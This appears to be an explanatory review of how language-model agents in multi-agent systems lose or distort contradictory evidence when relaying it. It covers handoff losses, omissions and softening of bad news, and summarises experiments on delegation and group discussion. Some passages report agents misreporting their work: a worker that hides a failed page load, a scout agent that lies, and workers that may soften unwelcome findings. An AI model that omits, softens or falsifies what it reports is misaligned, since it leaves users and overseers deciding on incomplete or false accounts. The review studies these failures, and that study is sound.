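# How faithfully language model agents relay contradictory evidence to one another

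## How one agent comes to depend on another's report

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes what comes next. Companies now build systems in which several models, or several copies of one model, share a task. Some read the source material, and another writes the conclusion from their reports. The model that writes the conclusion may never see a source. If one document contradicts the others, the contradiction reaches the conclusion only if a model that read the document passes it on. Most direct measurements of how often this happens date from 2026.

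### Why the work is divided

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions it requests. The model writes a request to search the web or open a file, the software runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes its next step. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The context is all the text the model has at a given step, from the user's instructions to the last page it opened. An agent can use only what is in its context or what it learned in training, so it has to look up anything else.

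An agent's context fills quickly because a single search can return several long pages. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for intermediate output burying useful information, and "context rot" for performance declining as less relevant detail accumulates. One remedy is to divide the work among several agents. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the release years of five books. A single agent that looks up each title in turn still carries the pages about the first book while it searches for the fifth, whereas five agents with separate contexts each carry only their own pages. The five can also work at the same time and together read more than would fit in one agent's context.

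The evidence on whether dividing work among agents is worthwhile is mixed. Anthropic reported that a group of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation, but that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as an ordinary chat. It also warned that the design was poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between agents. Stojanovska and colleagues tested lookups of independent facts and found that requiring delegation lowered accuracy in 21 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, and raised it in 10. The design spread anyway, and in March 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) described it as widely supported among coding agents.

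### What passes between a lead and its workers

The lead agent, also called an orchestrator, manager or senior agent, assigns the work, receives the reports and produces the conclusion. Workers, also called subagents or executors, carry out parts of the task, each in its own context.

A worker begins with little beyond what the lead writes for it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an ordinary worker gets a message summarising the task, some standing instructions and details of its working environment. It doesn't see the lead's conversation with the user or the files the lead has already opened. In *Hermes*, a system in which a model reasons through repeated delegation, a worker never even sees the original problem (*Hermes*, 2026). The worker's results therefore depend heavily on the assignment. Anthropic recommends including an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources,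 and clear boundaries. Its early leads gave instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", after which one worker studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

A worker returns its findings to the lead as a message, summary or note, and this transfer is the handoff. In the experiments of Stojanovska and colleagues, the lead received only each worker's final answer, without the searches and pages behind it. Handoffs are deliberately short, because a worker that returned everything it had read would fill the context that delegation was meant to save. Claude Code offers a variant, the fork, that starts with a copy of the lead's entire conversation, but Anthropic explains that a fork also returns only its final result. The lead can send a finished worker another question, and the worker resumes with its history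 intact, but the lead needs some reason to ask.

### Four hundred customers, or 340

Suppose a buyer is considering a small software company and gives its files to a lead agent, which must advise on the asking price. The lead assigns the seller's presentation to one worker agent and the billing records to another. The presentation lists 400 customers, but the billing records list 340.

The presentation worker reports that the company has 400 customers, has grown for three years and sells mainly to dental practices. The billing worker reports that invoices go out monthly, that most customers pay within thirty days and that no customer accounts for more than 5% of revenue. Both summaries are accurate. The lead advises the buyer that the company has 400 customers and that most of them pay on time.

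The lead's reasoning is reasonable given its context. It would need two customer counts to notice a conflict, and it has only one. The billing summary describes payment times, and nothing in it indicates that a customer count is missing. The lead may well be able to open the billing records or question the worker, but neither report gives it a reason to. So the buyer prices the company on 400 customers when the billing records support 15% fewer.

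The billing worker is no better able to detect the problem, because 340 is an unremarkable number in its own file and is alarming only when compared with a presentation that the worker never opened. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same case, with two revenue figures for one company and year, and a worker that leaves one out of an otherwise accurate summary. They built a benchmark around such conflicts, and when they made delegation mandatory, workers reported both figures for only 35.2% of the conflicting pairs they had collectively read. Delegation is a poor fit for the two files in the invented sale because of how they depend on each other, but the lead could not have had that information when it divided them.

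A careful check of the reports may not catch the gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes written from medical consultations, made pairs that differed by a single planted error, and had language models score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the checking procedure, the models scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text to point at. Those models also had the full transcript, whereas the lead in the example has only the summary.

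### Four points of loss

In the example, the worker read the figure of 340 but did not report it. The figure could also have been lost at other points. The lead might not have assigned the billing records to anyone, or the worker might have stopped before the page with the count. If the worker had reported the figure, the lead might still have carried 400 into its valuation without comparing the two numbers. Or the lead might have seen both counts, prudently valued the company on 340 customers, and given the buyer a lower price without mentioning the discrepancy. The price would be sensible, but the buyer would not know that the seller's presentation may be wrong about other things too.

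Zhang and colleagues measure whether evidence is present at four corresponding stages: what the agents read, what the workers report, what the lead has available and what appears in the final report. The correspondence is not exact. If a figure reaches the lead but is absent from the final report, one would need a record of the lead's reasoning to tell whether the lead ignored it or relied on it silently. The final report can also include both figures, pages apart, without noting that they disagree, so the benchmark separately grades whether the report flags the conflict.

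It is hard to tell from the final text where the loss occurred. In the first three cases, the buyer may read the same confident sentence about 400 customers. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize evaluations that score only the final answer, because a fluent, well-cited answer cannot show whether the lead weighed the reports it received or merely combined them.

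### Omission, softening and lost qualification

A worker that leaves the count out of its report altogether is omitting evidence. It can also soften evidence by making a serious finding sound minor, as people often do with bad news. For example, the billing worker might find 60 accounts with no invoice for a year and report "minor differences in the customer records". The lead then at least has a phrase it could follow up, though the wording discourages it from doing so.

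Dropping a qualification has the opposite effect and makes a tentative finding sound certain. Fox and colleagues found this in notes that clinicians wrote themselves, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A small grammatical change can be enough. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a shift from past to present tense as broadening the claim, because a result about the people in one study becomes a statement about people now. Similarly, "340 customers paid in March" can become "the company has 340 paying customers".

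Leaving out a qualification can even create a conflict. If the billing records cover only customers who pay directly, and another 60 pay through a reseller, then a total of 400 customers and a billing count of 340 are both right. If a worker leaves out the words "direct customers only", its report to the lead will contain a contradiction that isn't in the files.

Claims that an agent omits need to be counted separately from claims that it repeats without their limitations. In one test, Xie and colleagues had a lead agent act as a parliamentary committee chair and gave it witness claims, each with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or provisional status. They sorted the claims into those the chair cited in its report with limitations, those it cited without them, and those it omitted. They measured limitation loss as the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations, so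 the measure excludes omitted claims.

All of these losses can occur without any agent lying. A worker that shortens a file without knowing what the lead will compare it with can drop a figure, a warning or a caveat.

### When an omission is unfaithful

Every summary leaves something out, so omission alone is not a fault. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise clinical note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation, and that their benchmark is stricter than good clinical practice. Accuracy is not a sufficient test either, since the billing summary is accurate. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which concerns summaries of financial disclosures, has an agent check whether a summary claims more than the source supports and, separately, whether it covers the material passages. The billing worker's summary would fully pass the first check. Whether it would pass the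 second depends on whether the customer count is material, which cannot be determined from the billing file alone.

Whether a summary is faithful depends on what the recipient has to decide. If the lead were asked only whether customers pay promptly, the billing summary would be enough and the count would be unnecessary. But the lead was asked about the price, and the summary is inadequate for that because it omits the count. Faithful relay means passing on the evidence the recipient needs for its decision, with the strength, limits and source of that evidence unchanged. The source matters because a lead that receives both numbers must choose between them, and 340 comes from invoices while 400 comes from a document written to sell the company.

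This standard is hard to meet for a worker that may not know what the decision is. Models also do not readily agree on what is important, even when they see the same material. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but the pair of models and the set of details were also different.

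There is also evidence that omissions sometimes do little harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a study of how stored user preferences can strip important information from a model's replies, had another model read the replies and make a plan. Harmful plans became detectably more common in only one of six altered conditions, at 23% against 20%, which is a weak result with that many comparisons. The study attributes this to the reader being a capable model, which filled gaps from its own knowledge and grew less confident when a reply was very short. Neither safeguard would help the buyer much, because a model is unlikely to have learned in training how many customers a small private company bills, and the billing summary is not short enough to lower the model's confidence.

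### A worker's own failures

Relaying what a source contains is different from reporting a problem with the work. The count of 340 is evidence about the company. If the last sheet of the billing records will not open, the problem is with the worker's search, and a faithful summary of the other sheets will not reveal it. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a worker that could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated readers. The worker did not report this, and the lead kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

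Software can supply some of these notices without relying on the worker. If a server error cuts off a worker in Anthropic's Claude Code after it has written part of its answer, the tool passes that part to the lead with a note that the worker did not finish. It also marks the output as partial when a worker reaches its turn limit. These notices cover runs that stop early. If a worker fails to open one sheet but finishes normally, the worker has to mention the failure in its report. Otherwise, if the report lists no disputed invoices, the lead cannot tell whether there were none or whether they were all on the unopened sheet.

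## What theory and the study of human organisations predict

In the invented company sale, the billing worker had one chance to lose the count of 340, when it wrote to the lead. A system with more layers has more such chances. Long before anyone connected two language models, economists and psychologists worked on versions of two questions: how quickly evidence can be expected to disappear as layers are added, and whether unwelcome evidence will disappear faster than the rest.

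### Loss over repeated handoffs

The simplest formal result concerns a relay chain, in which each agent sees only the message from the one before it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models a chain where the first agent answers a yes-or-no question and the others pass the answer along. The paper defines the signal as the probability that the answer is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so an answer certain to be right scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. If each handoff keeps a fraction g of the signal and no agent adds evidence, a fraction g^L remains after L handoffs.

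When g is 0.9, a handoff reverses the answer one time in twenty. Over five handoffs the factor is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The final message is then right about 80% of the time if the first agent was always right, and about 68% of the time if the first agent was right only 80% of the time.

The formula assumes that every handoff is equally reliable, that errors at different handoffs are independent and that a "yes" is as likely to become a "no" as the reverse. It also assumes that no agent goes back to the source, since an agent that reopened the billing records would add evidence. Equal reliability is doubtful for written summaries, because the first summary may strip out most of the detail and leave a few sentences that later agents can repeat almost intact. The loss would then come early and level off. Liu and colleagues checked their theory in synthetic simulations, without running any language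 models.

They also prove that an ideal reader who sees every original message can never do worse than one who sees only a summary of them, because the first reader could always write the summary itself. Relaying alone therefore can't improve on the original evidence, and any gain has to come from something else, such as the extra reading that several agents can do. The proof doesn't show that a single agent will beat a group, because real models have limited contexts and may use long ones badly.

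### Two halves of a contradiction

A contradiction is more easily lost than a single fact because both halves of it have to reach the lead agent. Suppose two workers each hold one half and each reports it with probability 0.6, independently of the other. The lead receives both halves 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), exactly one half 48% of the time and neither 16% of the time. The second case is the most worrying because the lead sees one claim and no sign that anything contradicts it, as in the company sale. If a second layer of summarising passes on each half at the same rate, both arrive only 13% of the time. Even with one layer, each worker would have to report its half about 95% of the time for both to arrive nine times in ten.

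This is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. The result is close to the 35.2% of conflicting pairs that workers reported in full in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, but this doesn't support the assumptions, because rates of 0.9 and 0.4 would also give 36%. Unequal rates are plausible. The seller's presentation may put its customer count on the first page while the billing count is deep in a spreadsheet. If the workers report these counts at rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but they report both only 27% of the time.

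Independence is also doubtful, because two copies of one model may share habits, such as mentioning a customer count whenever they find one. The agents would then tend to relay both halves or omit both. If each half is relayed 60% of the time, both could arrive together as often as 60% of the time.

The case against dividing the files depends on a single agent seeing that the two figures conflict, which gives it a reason to report both that neither separate worker has. If it instead included each figure 60% of the time without regard to the other, it could do just as badly as the separate workers.

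### Senders with interests of their own

Nobody in these calculations wants anything. In the model of Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and the action affects them both. Sobel and Crawford look for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. They find that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the message can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.)

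A small example shows why exact reports fail. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. The receiver wants to rate the project at its true score, the sender wants a rating 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the rating it wants. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender whose project scored 50 would report 60. In the most informative stable arrangement, the sender says only whether the score is below or above 30, and the receiver responds with a rating of 15 or 65. A sender with a score of exactly 30 wants a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Senders with any other score strictly prefer the true message. If the sender wanted a rating 25 or more points too high, its messages would convey nothing.

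*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) applies the idea to offices where a manager needs good news and "on track" no longer means anything. It connects the idea with Prendergast's theory of "yes men". In that theory, when a boss judges staff subjectively, subordinates have a reason to report what the boss already believes, because contradicting the boss risks making them look incompetent.

A different family of models better fits a worker that omits information but says nothing false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie. In the basic version, a receiver who knows that the sender has the evidence can treat silence as a bad sign, which pushes the sender to disclose. The lead in the company sale can't reason this way because it doesn't know that the billing records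 contain a customer count.

### A second route for the message

One protection against an unreliable intermediary is a route that avoids it. Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust Communication on Networks*, study a sender and a receiver who can communicate only through others. They show that at least two paths with no intermediary in common are necessary and sufficient for the network to reproduce what direct communication would achieve, whatever the intermediaries want and even if one of them misbehaves at each stage. If every path passes through the same person, that person controls everything the receiver learns.

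The paths are not enough if everyone simply forwards the message and the receiver takes a vote. Suppose the sender transmits 340 along three paths. An intermediary on the first path changes it to 400, and at the next stage an intermediary on the second changes it to 370. The receiver sees 400, 370 and 340. It could see the same values if the sender had transmitted 400 and intermediaries on the second and third paths had changed it to 370 and 340. Laclau and colleagues' protocol solves this with group messages and repeated rounds, 28 of them in their example. In that example, a simple vote would also work if there were two more separate paths.

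For agents, a second route can mean a second worker reading the same file. If two workers read each file in the earlier illustration, and all four report independently at a rate of 0.6, each half reaches the lead 84% of the time. Both halves arrive 71% of the time, up from 36% with one reader per file. If both readers of a file always omit the same things, the figure stays at 36%. Copies of one model with the same instructions may be closer to this second case, in which case the second reader adds little.

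Shared errors also make voting less effective. Liu and colleagues analyse trees of agents in which each agent takes the majority answer from the agents below it. When each agent combines three answers and g = 0.9, a weak signal grows by about 35% per layer if errors are independent. If the correlation between errors exceeds about 0.78, the signal shrinks with every layer. Even when voting works as intended, it risks losing contradictory evidence, because a finding that only one worker holds is always in the minority.

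### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists have tested whether people relay unwelcome messages less fully than welcome ones. In the original experiment by Rosen and Tesser (1970), participants heard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news. A confederate then arrived, posing as Lester. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told him there was a message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% passed that on, but only 26% of those who had heard it was bad did so, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

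Whether people pass on bad news depends on who is listening. Head and colleagues describe a 1972 follow-up in which all participants passed on good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When an uninvolved third party returned to the room instead, 85% of participants told them about the call and whether the news was good or bad.

Psychologists still disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. The consultancy The Decision Lab, on its page *The MUM Effect*, summarises an experiment by Bond and Anderson in which participants gave people their test results. Participants delivered bad results more slowly than good ones only if they believed they were visible to the test-taker, which suggests concern for their own image. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports an experiment with 165 pairs and also favours that explanation.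 But in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine telling a close friend about a failed exam, and fear of distressing the friend predicted their reluctance far better than fear of blame did. Dibble's students reported how they would feel, whereas the other two experiments timed what people did.

An explicit duty to relay information may change the pattern. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to their staff. They expected the students to use memos to avoid delivering bad news in person, but the students chose face-to-face meetings more often than memos or phone calls. Head and colleagues suggest that the managerial role and the instruction to relay explain why their result differs from earlier work. According to The Decision Lab, Fulk and Mani surveyed over 300 employees at a public utility by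 questionnaire and linked unclear roles to more distortion of reports sent upwards.

### When inferences replace evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon observed that people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. This can happen even when the evidence contains no bad news. They called it uncertainty absorption, because the doubts stay with the person who saw the evidence. The recipient can do little to check the inference and has to trust whoever made it.

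Suppose the billing worker finds ten months of steady invoices and two months with no records, and concludes that revenue is stable. If it reports only "revenue is stable", the lead can't tell that two months are missing. If the lead then writes that the company has dependable income, the buyer receives an inference drawn from another inference. Each step may be sensible given what came before, but the buyer can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

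### Which mechanisms need a motive

A worker agent has no career to protect and will not face someone angered by bad news. Prendergast's account of yes men assumes a boss whose opinion affects the worker's future, and Crawford and Sobel's model assumes a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's. Neither condition obviously holds between two copies of a model working on one task. It would be a mistake to apply the human percentages to agents or to attribute an omitted figure to fear.

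Agents may hold back bad news as people do, even without sharing their motives. Language models learn from human writing, which often softens bad news, and further training that rewards replies people like could strengthen the habit. A worker agent's assignment can also conflict with what the lead agent needs, for example when the worker is told to make the case for buying a company. Agents may therefore favour good news when they relay findings, but researchers would have to measure this separately from the loss that affects good and bad news alike.

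Loss over repeated handoffs, the arithmetic of divided pairs and uncertainty absorption don't depend on the sender having a motive. They need only a sender that shortens its material and a recipient that doesn't see the original. Both conditions are normal in delegated work, so these mechanisms are a safer basis for predictions than ones that require a motive.

### Predictions that experiments can check

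The most direct test for something like the MUM effect is to change whether a fact is welcome while keeping everything else the same. In the company sale, an experimenter could replace the billing count of 340 with 460. Both numbers differ from the presentation's figure by 60 customers, but only 340 is bad news about the company. If workers omit evidence only because they are summarising, they should omit the two numbers equally often. If they are reluctant to pass on bad news, as people are, they should omit 340 more often. The 1972 follow-up suggests that this difference should be larger when the lead writes to the buyer than when the worker writes to the lead.

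Comparing a single agent that reads both files with two workers that read one each, under the same length limit, would test whether dividing the files causes the loss. The single agent should keep more pairs together, even if it reports individual facts no more often. Adding a second reader for each file should help a lot if the readers' omissions are independent, but hardly at all if both readers omit the same facts.

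Liu and colleagues' formula predicts that each handoff in a relay chain removes the same fraction of what remains. If the first summary causes most of the loss, later handoffs should remove little. Uncertainty absorption also implies that qualifications should disappear sooner than the claims they qualify, whether the news is good or bad.

Different instructions could help separate the causes. Telling a worker that it has a duty to report unwelcome findings should reduce reluctance, as a clear role seems to do among people. It would help the billing worker less, because that worker left out 340 when the number looked unremarkable. Telling it that the lead is checking the seller's customer count would help more.

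## Experiments that divide the evidence among several agents

Zhang and colleagues ran the fullest comparison between one agent that reads everything and several agents that each read a part. They used 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of long legal tasks. In these tasks, agents work through directories of documents and write a report of red flags. For each task, the researchers took numbers that appeared in several places and changed them in some of those places, so that one folder might give a different revenue figure from the rest. They planted five to seven contradictions per task, 73 in all. The agents got the ordinary instructions, which didn't hint that the files had been altered.

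### Three policies and four stages

Each task ran under three delegation policies. Under "None", a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. Under "Optional", the lead agent could read documents itself, create worker agents and give them overlapping material. Under "Required", workers read separate sets of documents, and the lead had to write from their findings without opening a document. Three small models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each policy, for a total of 438 observations per policy. All runs had the same spending limit per task, so no policy could do better because of a larger budget.

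Zhang and colleagues logged the traffic between agents and looked for the planted figures at each of the four stages, from the documents read to the final report. The lead's evidence includes anything it read itself. At each stage t they computed pair recall:

R(t) = (1/N) × Σ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ(t)]

N is the number of observations, Gᵢ is the pair of conflicting figures in observation i, and Eᵢ(t) is the set of those figures present at stage t. The bracket equals 1 if both figures are present and 0 if either is missing.

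Pair recall does not measure whether a report notes the disagreement, so conflict detection has a separate measure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded each final report and counted a contradiction as detected only if the report explicitly flagged it and handled the numerical comparison correctly.

### More pairs read, fewer conflicts flagged

| Policy | Pair recall: documents read | Pair recall: worker reports | Pair recall: lead's evidence | Pair recall: final report | Conflict detection |
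|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | no workers | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Optional | 62.8% | 12.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Every percentage in the table is a share of the same 438 observations. Mandatory delegation increased how often agents read both figures, but detection was slightly lower than with a single agent. Workers collectively read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of them, and the lead could learn of the figures only through those reports.

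The single agent also lost most of its pairs, even though it had no handoff. It read both figures in 50.2% of cases but reported both in only 18.3%. Leads under Required received far fewer pairs but used them better, flagging 58 of the 107 that reached them, whereas single agents made 71 detections from about 220 pairs. Pair recall fell by 44 points at the handoff, yet detection ended up only three points below the single agent's, probably because worker summaries filter out many pairs that nobody would have noticed anyway. The 44-point loss of evidence greatly overstates how many warnings the user lost.

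### One reader or two

Under Required, the final reports flagged a larger share of contradictions than single agents did only when one worker had read both figures. In these 111 cases, the reports flagged 34.2%, against 22.5% for single agents on the same contradictions. In the other 190 cases, the two figures had gone to different workers, and the reports flagged 10.0%, against 18.9% for single agents.

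Part of the difference arises at the handoff. Workers left out at least one figure in 73.2% of split cases and 50.5% of single-reader cases. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for divided pairs and with the expectation that an agent holding both figures has a reason to mention them together.

Leads often missed the conflict even when they received both figures. They flagged 72.2% of conflicts when both figures came from one contributor, but only 17.1% (6 of 35) when the figures came from different contributors. This may be because a contributor that has seen both figures can report the conflict itself, so the lead only has to repeat it. When the figures arrive in separate reports, the lead has to make the comparison without being told which of many numbers to compare. The gap is very large, but 35 cases is a small group, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation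 directly.

### Whether the division caused the loss

Zhang and colleagues grouped the contradictions by whether one worker or two happened to read the conflicting figures in the Required runs, not by random assignment, so the split contradictions might have been harder to detect. The single agents' results suggest that they were only a little harder, since those agents detected 22.5% of the contradictions in the one-worker group and 18.9% of the split ones. The grouping also favours Required, because it includes only contradictions for which the workers had read both figures, while the single agent may have missed one. The comparison therefore overstates Required's advantage in the one-worker group and understates its deficit on split contradictions.

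A bigger difficulty is that the low detection rate in the Required condition can't be attributed to delegation alone, because the condition changes three things at once. The lead has to delegate, the documents are divided among the workers, and the lead can't open the sources. A lead that became suspicious of a customer count, for example, could not have checked it against the billing records.

Optional delegation removes these restrictions, and it had the highest detection rate for all three models. The two GPT models' rates were 7.5 and 2.1 points higher than with a single agent, but not because workers delivered both figures. These models created workers in only 9 and 10 of their 22 runs, and the workers reported both figures only once in each model's 146 observations. The gains therefore do not establish that leads do best when they can choose what to delegate.

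Haiku created workers in all 22 runs and accounts for 21 of the 35 extra detections. Working alone, it read both figures for only 21.2% of the pairs, compared with 69.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Optional delegation raised Haiku's share to 56.2%. So the pooled gain comes mostly from a model that read too little by itself. Mandatory delegation lowered detection by 5.5 points for each GPT model and raised it by 2.1 points for Haiku.

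The evidence is too weak to establish that mandatory delegation lowers detection overall. The pooled fall from 16.2% to 13.2% amounts to 13 detections, and the observations are not fully independent, because they come from 73 contradictions in 11 tasks, each tried six times. Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error, and they chose retrospectively which GPT-5.6 checkpoints to grade under Required. A manual check also found three passes given for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted one. The contrast between one reader and two is better supported, although it too comes from small models and only numerical conflicts.

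Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, fixed the division of the documents in advance. He planted four contradictions in each of four long documents. In one contract, for example, one section sent all disputes to arbitration while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Either a single agent read the whole document, or five workers, unaware of each other, reviewed separate sections and the system merged their reviews. Ten models were tested, and for every model that could find the contradictions alone, the detection rate fell by at least two-thirds when the work was divided.

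An audit then found that the workers' assignments named sections that did not match the documents. Fukui corrected the assignments for two documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than those in the Harvey LAB experiment. Detection fell from 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) to 12 of 80 (15.0%), so the faulty assignments had not caused the original drop. However, this design is an extreme case because no agent had access to the whole document. The grading model also received only the first 8,000 characters of each report, which would exaggerate the drop if the merged reports were longer.

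Separate readers can do better if they can look up each other's findings. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that post messages to a store they can all search. In one case, four agents read software documentation that contained a contradiction. In one passage, files shrank from 960 MB to 400 MB, and in another they shrank to 720 MB. One agent posted the first figure at step 2. At step 218, another agent read the second figure, searched the store, found the earlier message and reported the contradiction. Three of the four final answers included it, while a single agent working alone missed it. This is a selected case and doesn't provide a success rate.

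### Hidden profiles

Other experiments replace the lead and workers with a group of equals who talk to one another. Many of these use the hidden profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study how people pool information. The facts that everyone holds favour the wrong option, and each member also holds a fact that helps identify the right one. Human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and settle on the wrong option.

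*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and is across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and is through a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill but not the driveway. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill. Each private fact means little on its own, and the agents aren't told that the others know different things.

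Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, whereas single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people with all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the single-agent scores are high partly because the researchers kept only those that it could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. This selection doesn't explain why discussion brought groups so little closer to the single-agent scores.

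Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four Claude agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes for groups of Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% for the other models. Single agents with all the facts chose it close to 100% of the time. If the agents had voted at random, the better option would have won three or four votes 31% of the time. Most of the groups did about as well as guessing or worse, and at 17% the shared facts must have led them to favour the wrong option.

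The Mythos 5 result shows that agents that divide the evidence do not always pool it poorly. It is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that performance improves with model intelligence, because it is a single model far ahead of a cluster of others. Li and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

A vote doesn't show whether an agent withheld its fact or mentioned it and failed to persuade the others. Li and colleagues favor the first explanation, because their agents could use private facts once someone had disclosed them but did little to get others to disclose them. The second would call for agents to give a lone dissenter more credit, which is risky when some agents lie. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied,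 and agents that trusted every scout did badly. A lead agent must also decide how much to trust a worker that contradicts the rest, and experiments on lead agents test whether they simply follow the majority.

### Facts lost in discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a method called DelibTrace to track facts through agents' discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. DelibTrace breaks the background of a disputed question into short factual statements and marks those whose omission could change how someone judges the question. It then distributes the statements among agents and checks which ones still appear in the agents' messages after each round.

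Each agent began with a position, yes or no, and wrote a post containing its facts. In each of three discussion rounds, it then read other agents' posts and wrote a new one. Agents were told to keep the facts they knew as far as possible, but in these rounds an agent's prompt contained only the question, its own last post and the latest posts of the agents it could hear from. Once a fact had dropped out of every post, no agent could recover it.

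The opening posts contained nearly all the important facts. After three rounds, the share of important facts that appeared in at least one agent's post had fallen by 21.7 to 72.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the material and which agents could read each other's posts. When the material was news stories and all the agents could read each other's posts, 32% of the important facts still appeared with GPT-4.1, 65% with Gemini 3 and 72% with Qwen 3.5.

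Wan and colleagues also report falls of 60.5 to 84.8 points for individual agents, but an agent's score also drops when it learns facts from others, so the figures for the whole group are the better guide. The score is the number of facts an agent has kept divided by the number it either started with or now mentions. An agent that started with four facts, kept them all and learned four more from others would score only 50%.

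Discussion seems to cause much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own posts about news stories three times without reading anyone else's, retention of important facts fell by 19.2 points, compared with 67.8 points with discussion. Wan and colleagues suggest that agents lose evidence as they respond to one another, summarise and move towards agreement.

Lack of space may explain more of the lost facts than agreement does, because each agent has to fit its own facts and its reactions to everyone else into one paragraph. Agents told to be stubborn went on disagreeing, but the number of facts they kept changed only slightly. GPT-4.1 lost the most facts, and in a separate test it wrote the shortest news summaries, averaging 87 words against 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. Groups that mixed the three models kept 60% of the important facts on news stories, which Wan and colleagues take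 as a sign that diversity slows the loss. But single-model groups average 56% across the three models, so most of the apparent benefit could come from replacing some GPT-4.1 agents with models that write more.

The effect of this loss is less clear. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present after three rounds would give a significantly misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news stories. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were important (0.541 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so both the choice of facts and GPT-5's assessments involve a good deal of judgement. In another test, groups reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of moral cases that a single model with the full background had judged correctly. Because the test included only cases the single model got right, some of the groups' errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

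### What workers left out of simple lookups

The experiments so far use designed contradictions or puzzles. Stojanovska and colleagues asked for plain facts, such as the publication years of books or the growth rates of economies, and still found problems with relaying evidence. Delegation lowered scores the most when the facts were newer than the model's training data. Averaged over four models and four sets of questions, a single agent and forced delegation both scored 77% on older facts, but on newer facts the single agent scored 75% and forced delegation 66%. A lead agent that can't recall the answer from training depends much more on the assignment it gives the worker and on the worker's report.

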